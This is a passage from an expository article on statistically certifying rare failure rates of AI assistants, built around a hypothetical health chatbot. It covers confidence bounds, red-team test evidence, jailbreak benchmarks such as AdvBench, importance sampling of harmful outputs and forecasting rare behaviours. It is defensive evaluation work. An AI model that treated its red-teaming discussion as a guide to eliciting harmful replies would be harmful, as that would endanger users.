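A more familiar calculation adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate, giving 2.09% + 1.645 × 0.38% ≈ 2.7%. Because none of the four high-risk conversations contained a failure, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero for that type, which amounts to assuming that the assistant never fails in emergencies. Under that assumption, the result is consistent with the company's claim that fewer than 3% of conversations contain unsafe advice. Assuming instead that the assistant always fails in emergencies raises the result to 3.2%, so support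 for the claim depends on what the company infers about emergencies from only four conversations.

### What a clean result is worth as evidence

Kaur approaches the same problem from a different direction. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful outputs, and developers often cite a test with no harmful outputs as evidence of safety. Kaur asks how far such a result should move somebody who is undecided between two failure rates, a higher rate *p* and a lower, acceptable rate *rp*. The answer is the likelihood ratio, the chance of a clean test at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower one:

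likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]<sup>*n*</sup>

The new odds of the higher rate are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is near 1, the clean test has hardly changed the odds.

Kaur usually sets *r* to 0.5, so the two candidate failure rates are *p* and half of *p*. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a run with no failures on all 520 gives a ratio of 0.77. Somebody who had thought the two rates equally likely would then give the higher one a 44% chance. For the health company's four emergencies with no failures, and candidate rates of 10% and 5%, the ratio is 0.81.

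The next table shows how many clean cases it takes to reduce the odds of the higher rate by a given factor, with the lower rate always half the higher one.

| Higher rate | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

Kaur chooses the factor by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes are. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates seem equally likely before testing, a test with no failures has to reduce the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of 100.

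Turning the formula around gives a rate below which no affordable test is informative. If *N* is the largest number of independent cases anyone can test, and τ is the likelihood ratio required, then the lowest rate at which a clean test can meet the requirement is about

−ln τ / (*N* × (1 − *r*))

With 100,000 prompts and a required factor of only two (τ = 0.5), the boundary is 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000. If the health company could find and grade 1,000 emergencies, the boundary would be 0.14% for a factor of two and 0.46% for a factor of ten. Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for harms rarer than the boundary and rely on other evidence.

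The boundary depends on the grading rule, because a stricter grader who counts borderline replies as failures will find a higher failure rate. The higher rate can bring a category within reach of testing, but the certificate then covers a broader kind of failure. How much a clean test shifts the odds between two candidate failure rates depends on how far apart they are. With 299 clean cases, the odds of a 1% rate fall by a factor of 4.5 against a 0.5% rate and by a factor of 15 against a 0.1% rate. The same 299 cases support a 95% certificate for a 1% limit, but the probability that the true rate is below that limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on which rates seemed plausible before the test.

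Kaur also calculates how often a system with a given failure rate would produce a clean test. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, a test with the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, another public benchmark, would be clean 73.1% of the time, and one with AdvBench's 520 prompts would be clean 59.4% of the time. The formula is (1 − 0.001)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of prompts. Kaur writes that more than 2,995 prompts are needed to bring the chance below 5%, but exactly 2,995 is enough, as the paper's table shows. Kaur assumes the failure rates in these calculations rather than measuring them on any model, and claims no new mathematics.

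The same benchmarks look much better at a rate of 1%. A clean run on AdvBench gives an upper bound of 0.57%, and Kaur objects to critics who dismiss such tests as worthless. Kaur also compares candidate rates of 1% and 0.5% over 520 prompts, and finds that a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This is easy to misread, because both results favor the lower rate. About five failures would be expected at 1%, so a single failure reduces the odds of 1% by a factor of 6.8, compared with 13.7 for a clean run. If the lower rate is still half the higher, one failure in 520 favors the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%.

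Showing that a new version is safer than the old one takes far more cases than certifying a single version. Kaur estimates that a test would need about 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's paper has only 2,100 items.

A skilled tester who adapts to the system's answers can provide stronger evidence from fewer attempts. Suppose such a tester would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed attempt reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would when the candidate failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. If the tester would break an acceptable system 85% of the time, the factor is only 1.5. Kaur stresses that the whole attempt is one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages, because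 each message depends on the answers before it. A developer has to try the same tester on a system known to be unsafe to establish the 90% figure, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report doing so. The result also describes how well the system withstands that tester, so it can't replace a failure rate among ordinary users.

### Cases that are not independent

All these sample sizes assume that each case is drawn independently. Test cases often come in groups that pass or fail together, and ten cases from one such group provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

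One cause is near-duplicate prompts, which test writers often produce from a few templates. Kaur measured the similarity of prompts by the words they share and found an average of 0.18 among benchmark prompts, compared with 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real users' queries. Similar wording is a reason to check whether failures cluster, though it doesn't prove that they do. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, the 128 clean replies to textbook emergencies came from eight written cases in 16 variants each. Treated as 128 independent cases, they give an upper bound of 2.3% on the failure rate. If variants of the same case always pass or fail together, there are only eight independent cases, and the bound is 31%.

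The usual measure of this loss is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the average number of cases in a group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives an effective sample size. With ten cases in a group and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 cases are worth about 158.

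Kaur warns against putting this effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which needs a count of real, independent trials. Kaur instead recommends a model in which the failure rate varies from group to group. Suppose the company ran each of 30 emergencies ten times and all 300 replies were safe. If the failure rate varies between emergencies according to a beta distribution, a standard choice, the upper bounds are as follows.

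| Correlation between replies to the same emergency | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 9.5% |

If the test produces no failures, the company can't estimate the correlation from it and so can't tell which row applies. It could use a value estimated from difficult conversations, where it has seen failures, or use the last row, which counts only the 30 emergencies.

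Reports of repeated runs also have to state whether they count prompts or responses. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. If one bad response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, but the published figures don't show how many of those were harmful.

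*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which studies tests of code-writing models, recommends running each problem two or three times in a pilot, never treating the runs as separate cases, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. To see why, suppose an assistant always fails in 10 of 100 conversations and never in the other 90. Ten runs of each give 100 failures in 1,000 replies, and the usual formula gives a margin of about 1.9 percentage points. The margin should be zero for those 100 conversations, because another round of runs would give exactly 10% again. It should be about 5.9 points for new conversations of the same kind, because the company has tested only 100 cases.

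Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites a similar finding by Zhou and colleagues from real tests of code-writing models. The usual interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. Ye develops intervals for the fixed set and tests them on 1,000 simulated problems, using a measure close to the share of problems that a model can ever solve. Increasing the runs per problem from 32 to 512 narrowed the typical interval from 14.9 to 3.2 percentage points. For new problems, even an analyst who knew the exact success rate on every tested problem would need an interval about 5.7 points wide. The health company's certificate concerns emergencies that future users will bring, so it needs the wider interval for new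 problems.

A rare type can also consist largely of cases from a few sources. Jiang and colleagues sorted patient records by how common each diagnosis is. The less rare group had 1,167 cases but only 81 diseases, and 405 of the cases were neurofibromatosis type 1. Most of the small language models they tested put the right diagnosis first in about 40% of cases in this group. That figure mostly reflected how well the models recognized a few well-known diseases, and it fell to about 10% when every disease counted equally.

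The ultra-rare group was less concentrated, with its largest disease supplying 9.7% of the cases, but outcomes still clustered strongly by disease. Jiang and colleagues estimate a design effect of 2.91, or somewhat more by a second method, so the 939 ultra-rare cases in their sample were equivalent to only 268 to 322 independent ones. They also tested rules meant to keep the error rate among accepted diagnoses below a promised level. When the calibration data and the test cases came from different diseases, the error rate exceeded that level in 11% to 44% of trials, compared with 13% to 23% when cases were split at random. A clinic will regularly see diseases that were missing from its calibration data.

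The health company could run into this problem if it filled its high-risk test with whatever emergencies were easiest to find. It might collect 299 clean conversations, 279 about chest pain and 20 about overdoses. But the bound for overdoses alone would be 13.9%, and the 1% limit would apply only to a population in which about 93% of emergencies involve chest pain. The company should report the number of cases from each source beside the total, and take at most one conversation from each user.

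### Wording the certificate

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to release AI systems, requires developers to fix the limit before the test. A claim counts as supported only if the upper bound is at or below that limit, and only for the stated population, versions, period and conditions. If the bound is above the limit, the claim is "unresolved", which Srivastava stresses does not mean safe. Fixing the limit first is useful because it stops developers from choosing one to fit the result, though nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions. Under *R-BED*, the company's claim that fewer than 1% of emergencies go wrong is unresolved, because its four clean replies give an upper bound of 52.7%.

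Suppose the company ran a larger pilot, found 299 emergencies from different users and saw no failures. Its certificate might read:

> We are 95% confident that our assistant gives unsafe advice in fewer than 1% of high-risk conversations, meaning those whose opening message contains signs of an emergency, such as chest pain or an overdose. The claim covers adults who use the released version of the assistant during its first six months, and it ends early if we change the version, its instructions or its safeguards. We drew 299 high-risk conversations at random from our pilot, at most one per user, and ran each once. A clinician who did not work on the assistant read every reply and found none unsafe. Before testing, we set the 1% limit, the number of conversations and the rule that no failures were allowed. We list the number of conversations for each kind of emergency separately. The claim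 assumes that emergencies will resemble those in the pilot, that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use, that failures in different conversations are independent, and that the clinician recognized every unsafe reply. The 1% limit is an average over all high-risk conversations, so it does not apply separately to any one kind of emergency. It also does not apply to emergencies that users first mention later in a conversation.

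## Testing more hard cases on purpose and correcting for it

A certificate for emergencies requires hundreds of emergency conversations, but a random sample of users' conversations contains only one per 200. The company can instead decide how many conversations of each type to grade, draw them at random within each type, and weight the results to match the deployment mix. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. A type is oversampled when it makes up a larger share of the tests than of deployment.

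### Drawing extra emergencies

Suppose the company extends its pilot to 100,000 conversations and has clinicians grade 2,000 of them, including every emergency.

| Case type | In the pilot | Graded | Chance of selection | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 90 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Difficult | 9,500 | 500 | 1 in 19 | 19 | 60 | 1,140 |
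| High-risk | 500 | 500 | 1 in 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | | | 70 | 2,040 |

Each graded conversation gets a weight equal to the inverse of its chance of selection, as households did in Horvitz and Thompson's surveys. This gives an estimated failure rate of 2,040 / 100,000, or 2.04%, close to the 2.09% from the original test. The raw rate of 70 in 2,000, or 3.5%, is too high because half of the graded conversations were hard cases.

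The upper bound on the failure rate in emergencies falls from 52.7% to 0.6%. The larger sample also removes the earlier doubt about whether fewer than 3% of all conversations contain unsafe advice. The average now has a standard error of 0.32 percentage points, so its upper bound is about 2.6%. Even at a 0.6% failure rate, emergencies would add only 0.003 points to the average.

The effective sample size is again misleading. It falls from 1,899 to about 1,208, but the standard error also falls, from 0.38 to 0.32 points, because the conversations with the largest weights are now the routine ones, which rarely fail.

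Finding the 500 emergencies takes the most work. Clinicians could read all 100,000 opening messages, or only the 900 or so that the company's classifier flags. About 400 of those would be real emergencies. The other 100 emergencies would have no chance of selection, so the certificate would cover only emergencies that the classifier recognizes. If the assistant failed in all 100 that the classifier missed, its failure rate in emergencies would be at least 20%. That is an extreme case, but the assistant may well overlook emergencies that the classifier overlooks.

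The remedy is to give the unflagged conversations a small, known chance of selection. If clinicians read one in 100 of them, they would find one missed emergency on average, and it would count as 100 emergencies. If the AI failed in that conversation, the estimated failure rate in emergencies would rise from 0% to about 20%. Known chances of selection make the estimate right on average, but it is still imprecise when so few of the missed emergencies enter the sample.

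### Dividing the tests among the types

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is the division of a fixed number of tests that makes the standard error of the average as small as possible. Each type gets a number of tests proportional to

share in deployment × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate))

The square root is the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail outcome, so a type gets more tests if it is common or if its outcomes are hard to predict.

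With failure rates of 1% for routine conversations, 12.5% for difficult ones and a guess of 1% for emergencies, the three products are 0.0895, 0.0314 and 0.0005. Out of 2,000 tests, emergencies would get 8. Even if the assistant failed in half of all emergencies, they would get only about 40. If the company used the 0% it observed in its original test, emergencies would get none.

The table compares four ways to allocate 2,000 tests, using the same failure rates. The last column assumes there are no failures among the sampled emergencies.

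| Design | Routine | Difficult | High-risk | Standard error of the average | Upper bound for emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 1,900 | 96 | 4 | 0.38 points | 52.7% |
| In proportion to deployment | 1,800 | 190 | 10 | 0.31 points | 25.9% |
| Neyman allocation | 1,475 | 517 | 8 | 0.27 points | 31.2% |
| Quota for emergencies | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.32 points | 0.6% |

Neyman's rule is designed to estimate the average precisely, but the average hardly depends on emergencies. To certify a limit for emergencies, the company needs a separate quota of emergency tests, set by that limit. In this example, assigning a quarter of the tests to emergencies leaves the average almost as precise as a random sample of the same size would, because the design also adds many difficult conversations, where the original test was weakest.

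### Hard cases that somebody wrote or picked

Developers often build a set of hard cases by writing them, generating them with a language model or collecting memorable failures. Such a set is quicker to assemble than a sample of 500 real emergencies, but its sampling probabilities are unknown. A conversation drawn from the pilot with a chance of 1 in 19 gets a weight of 19, because it represents 19 conversations. An overdose conversation invented by a clinician might represent ten real ones or none, so there is no way to calculate its weight.

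Without weights, the failure rate on the set applies only to the set. If the assistant failed in 10% of 500 invented emergencies, its failure rate in real ones could be lower, because the clinicians tried to make the invented cases difficult, or higher, because real users describe their symptoms less clearly. Adding more cases from the same writers would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't show whether the real rate is lower or higher. The company could use the set to find faults and check that a repair worked, but to put an upper bound on the failure rate in real emergencies, it would need evidence that the invented ones are at least as hard.

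*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes such a set at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. The company uses language models as graders, each checking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's crisis. False alarms had overwhelmed its analysts. To reduce them, the team rewrote the grading instructions, changed some of the models and often ran a grader several times, raising an alarm only if every run found a failure. It then tested the 21 graders on 570 synthetic failures. The team designed each failure to be unmistakable and dropped borderline cases.

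The graders caught all 570 cases. Each grader had between 12 and 79 cases, so the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the share caught is 73.5% for the smallest set and 95.4% for the largest. Rohlfs and colleagues present this as a check that the graders still flag severe failures, and say it does not estimate the share of all real failures that the graders catch.

The missing borderline cases matter because every run must agree before a failure is flagged. Suppose a single run flags an unmistakable failure 99% of the time and a borderline one 80% of the time. If runs are independent, all five will flag the unmistakable failure 95% of the time but the borderline one only 33% of the time. Testing only on unmistakable failures would therefore miss most of the drop in detection. The team also used the test set to choose among versions of its graders, and required the graders for critical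 failures to catch every case in it, so even the confidence intervals are somewhat optimistic. The changes did achieve their main purpose. On a separate benchmark, the share of alarms that were real rose from 0.6% to 49%, although the team used different methods to check the alarms before and after.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also concentrates on hard cases, but it keeps track of their probabilities. The evaluator draws cases from a proposal, a distribution in which failures are commoner than in deployment, and weights each one back. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of case *x* in deployment, *q*(*x*) its probability under the proposal, and *L*(*x*) its loss (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). With *n* cases drawn from the proposal,

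estimate = (1/*n*) × sum over sampled cases of [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *L*(*x*)

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true rate on average over many repetitions. To see this, take the average of one term over all the cases the proposal might produce:

sum over *x* of *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *L*(*x*) = sum over *x* of *p*(*x*) × *L*(*x*)

The two *q*(*x*) factors cancel, leaving the failure rate in deployment. This works only if the proposal can produce every case that could fail in deployment. Stratified oversampling is a simple version that gives all cases of the same type the same weight.

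The proposal affects the variance of the estimate, which is

(1/*n*) × [sum over *x* of *p*(*x*)² × *L*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) − (failure rate)²]

A failure contributes a lot to this sum if it is much less likely under the proposal than in deployment. If each case either always fails or never does, the best proposal draws only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in deployment. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so the variance would be zero. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the failure rate, but a close approximation can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed.

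A proposal that misses one kind of failure can give a wrong estimate with a narrow margin of error. Suppose 0.1% of conversations fail because the assistant overlooks a drug interaction, and another 0.1% because it overlooks a pregnancy. The company designs a proposal that makes the drug failures 100 times as common but, without noticing, makes the pregnancy failures 100 times as rare. In 1,000 conversations from this proposal, it would expect 100 drug failures, each with a weight of 0.01, which together add 0.1% to the estimate. In 99% of such tests, it would see no pregnancy failures and would report a failure rate of about 0.1%, half the true rate, with a margin of error of only about 0.02 percentage points. In the remaining 1%, a single pregnancy failure with a weight of 100 would push the estimate above 10%. The method is unbiased because the estimates still average 0.2% over all possible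 tests, but that doesn't help much if the company runs only one.

Defensive sampling limits the damage by drawing some cases from the original distribution. If these cases make up a tenth of the sample, no weight can exceed ten. In the example, the company would still miss the pregnancy failures about 90% of the time, but a failure that did appear would add about one percentage point instead of ten.

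If 500 random emergencies produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%. That bound also doesn't carry over to 500 cases drawn from a proposal, because the proposal may rarely or never include the kinds of cases that fail. If a tenth of the cases are drawn from the original distribution, the guaranteed bound is about 6%, roughly what 50 random cases would give.

### Learning where the failures are

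For real conversations, the weights are hard to compute because nobody knows the probability that a user will write a given message. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, avoided this problem by generating their inputs. They replaced the names and numbers in school mathematics problems with blanks, then filled in the blanks to create about 100,000 versions of each problem. Every version was equally likely, so they knew *p*(*x*) exactly. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000 inputs. Estimating that failure rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take about ten million random inputs.

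They found that failures clustered around particular values. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. In another, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

To find these clusters automatically, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which improves the proposal in rounds:

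1. Start with every value of every blank equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems from the current proposal, run the model and keep the problems it gets wrong.
3. Weight each of these by *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*), so that values don't seem more prone to failure just because the proposal favours them.
4. For each blank, calculate each value's share of the weighted failures.
5. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards these shares.
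6. After ten rounds, mix in some of the original distribution and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

In this experiment, a failure meant that the majority answer across several attempts at the same problem was wrong. The table shows how many times more inputs random sampling needed to give an equally narrow confidence interval, a ratio that varied greatly.

| Model and problem | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
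|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, problem 6 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 156 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, problem 0 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, problem 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Voting removes occasional slips and leaves the errors that a model makes consistently, so failures become more concentrated and easier to target. On problem 4, the failure rate was a relatively high 2.6% and failures were spread over many values, so targeting them could save little. The savings also come from the most efficient settings among those whose confidence intervals proved reliable when checked against a known failure rate. An evaluator who doesn't know the failure rate could not choose the settings this way.

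Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well when a system answers once instead of taking a vote, as the health assistant does. The method also needs failures to learn from. After 500 emergencies without a failure, step 3 would have nothing to weight and the proposal would not change. The method would be more useful for difficult conversations, where 60 failures could show which combinations of illnesses and medicines the assistant handles badly.

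### Rare replies to an ordinary question

Weights are easier to compute when the rare event is the model's reply. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. An evaluator with access to the model can multiply these probabilities to calculate how likely any given reply is.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by showing how much testers can miss by checking a single reply. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They compared one reply to each request, built from the most likely token at each step, with 10,000 replies generated at random.

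| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Generating 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They generate replies from a version of the model altered to fail more often, have another model judge which are harmful, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates generally matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate failure rates near 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 replies from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the time.

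In the earlier painkiller example, one reply in 10,000 recommends an overdose. Suppose an altered version of the assistant does so in 5% of replies. In 500 replies from the altered version, the company would expect 25 overdoses with an average weight of 0.002, which gives the correct rate of 0.01%. If the weights were all equal, the standard error would be about 20% of the estimate, and direct counting would need roughly 250,000 replies to do as well. Real weights are uneven, so the actual saving in replies would be smaller.

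The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. The reference counts came directly from 10,000 replies, so a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear only once on average. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are unreliable at very low rates, and they left out requests with a count of zero. The method also needs access to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), so a company that rents its model from another developer probably couldn't use it. A judge that misses a kind of harm will also miss it in the altered version.

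An accurate rate for one wording may also be a poor estimate of the rate for a slightly different one. When Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request 25 times, the estimated rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The company would therefore need to sample many users' versions of the painkiller question, and extrapolating to versions it hasn't seen is a separate forecasting problem.

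### When the altered model makes different mistakes

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) tested what happens when an altered model doesn't reproduce the original's failures. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write secure code, then estimated how often it still wrote insecure code.

The ALE method uses a series of altered models in which the failure becomes steadily more common. It collects about 1,000 graded replies from one of these models. The share of failures gives that model's failure rate, and the probabilities of the failed replies show how quickly the rate changes along the series. ALE then extrapolates back to the original model, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes at a constant pace.

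The extrapolation is sensitive to that pace. If 12% of the replies fail and the rate falls by a factor of five at each step, the estimate four steps back is 0.019%. If it falls by a factor of six, the estimate is 0.009%. Even so, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, including some for failure rates of only a few in 100,000.

In 29 of the 41 cases, the model had to complete a single short expression, and its failures took essentially one form. Importance sampling did best on these. Its typical error was a factor of 1.19 when a cross-entropy search chose the proposal, compared with 1.36 for ALE, but importance sampling needed about four times as many graded replies. The other 12 cases were whole functions, which can fail in several ways. The table gives five of them. Each estimate is divided by the direct count, so 1 is a perfect result. The first column shows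 how many of the real failures took a form also found among the altered model's failures.

| Real failures whose form appeared | Failure rate by direct count | ALE | Importance sampling, same replies | Importance sampling, cross-entropy proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
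| 97% | 0.019% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |

In the top row, importance sampling underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 60. In the next row, one rare failure with a large weight made the estimate 11 times too high, as a single pregnancy failure would in the earlier example. When the altered model reproduced nearly all the real failures, importance sampling was more accurate than ALE.

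Reichherzer and colleagues could calculate the first column only because they had first counted the real failures directly. An evaluator who needs these methods doesn't have that count, and finding many failures in the sample doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. In a separate experiment, they made the alteration stronger. Importance sampling's typical error stayed at a factor of 1.33, but it estimated one rate 283 times too low. The new sample did not include the one reply that had supplied 99% of the estimate under a weaker alteration.

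The comparison has limits. The cross-entropy version used a selection rule from Angell and colleagues but not their way of altering the model, which might have reproduced more of the failures. In the second and third rows, the real failures were code that used the safe function but did not catch an error, so the benchmark counted them as security failures even though the code did nothing unsafe. All the tests used one model and short pieces of code. But running both methods on the same replies requires almost nothing extra, and an evaluator can treat a large disagreement between them as a warning, even without a direct count.

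### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

Much of this work builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Researchers had studied a similar problem for image classifiers, and Wu and Hilton formulated it for language models as estimating the probability of an output too rare to appear in a random sample, given a known distribution of inputs. They used very small models with one to four layers, and the rare output was a particular token being the model's top choice. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

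Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling over inputs did better than methods that fit a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolate into its tail. Importance sampling is closely related to red-teaming, because both look for inputs that cause a failure, and they point out that any red-teaming method can provide a proposal distribution as long as the importance weights can be computed. Both also have trouble when those inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

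Comparing such methods requires a score for how wrong an estimate is. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *p̂*, it is

*p*/*p̂* − ln(*p*/*p̂*) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling produces when it finds no failures. The researchers therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which turned the zeros into positive numbers. An evaluator who doesn't know the true probabilities can't make that adjustment.

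*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) repeated the comparison without it, using a new loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The ranking of the other methods depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. When both kinds of error counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's new method beat the best of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method won because it tended to overestimate.

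A company deciding whether to release a health assistant would probably prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low. But a method that usually overestimates doesn't provide an upper bound with a stated confidence, and Parulekar and Liu describe their own results as estimates rather than certified limits. The "true" probabilities they compare their estimates against are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the standard error of its "true" probability is nearly half the value.

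## Forecasting failures rarer than any test can show

Suppose the health assistant gives a lethal piece of advice once in 10 million conversations. A test of a million random conversations would probably miss it, because the chance of even one such reply is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 9.5%

If a test of that size found no failures, the company could certify an upper limit on the failure rate of about three in a million, which is 30 times the true rate. If users then had 50 million conversations, about five would contain the lethal advice.

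Importance sampling can estimate how often the assistant fails on a question the company already has, but users will also ask questions the company doesn't have. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to forecast the risk from those questions. They look for a pattern in the riskiest questions of a small test and extend it to a much larger number of questions.

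### From a small test to a large deployment

A clean test records "no failure" for every query, even if some queries came much closer to failure than others. Jones and colleagues recover that difference with the elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. Their method has seven steps:

1. Draw *m* queries at random from those the system will receive.
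2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each one.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).
4. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries would score higher. For the *i*-th highest score, this share is *i* / (*m* + 1).
5. Fit a straight line, ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope *a* is negative.
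6. Extend the line to the score that one query in *n* exceeds, ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*.
7. Convert the score back into a probability, *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))).

(The paper prints a minus sign before *b* in step 6, which does not follow from its own equation for the line.)

The result is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. The conversion in step 3 is needed because a line fitted to the probabilities themselves would eventually rise above 100%. Scores have no upper limit, and every score converts back to a valid probability.

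Suppose the company wants to know how often its assistant will tell somebody with diabetes to stop taking insulin. It draws 1,000 diabetes questions at random from its pilot and estimates the elicitation probability of each. The ten highest scores lie on a straight line with a slope of about −4.51 and an intercept of about −15.6. On this line, the tenth-highest probability is 1 in 100,000 and the highest is 1 in 1,000.

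Going from the riskiest question in 100 to the riskiest in 1,000 changed the exponent from −5 to −3, multiplying it by 0.6. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the exponent by 0.6 again.

| Number of questions | Exponent | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.8 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.08 | 8.3% |
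| 1,000,000 | −0.65 | 22% |

Jones and colleagues use the same line to forecast two other quantities. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. In the example, about one question in 32 million would produce the dangerous advice more than half the time. The other is the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* queries gets a single reply:

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *pₙ*)

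The forecast chance of at least one failure in 100,000 questions is about 58%. The average failure rate is about 8.7 in a million, so a test with one reply to each of the 1,000 questions would have had less than a 1% chance of showing a failure. About 87% of the forecast failures come from the riskiest thousandth of questions, and the company's test contains roughly one such question.

Step 2 takes the most computation. Measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 by repeated sampling takes well over 100,000 replies to a single question. Only the ten highest probabilities matter, so the company could stop sampling early on questions that look safe, as Jones and colleagues suggest. It would have to allow for noise, though, because the ten highest of 1,000 noisy estimates tend to be too high. A newer method, described in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu,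 Didier and colleagues, 2026), repeatedly shifts sampling towards partial replies that look likelier to end in the rare event. The method estimates that likelihood from the model's internal activity, so it requires access to the model.

### Extreme value theory

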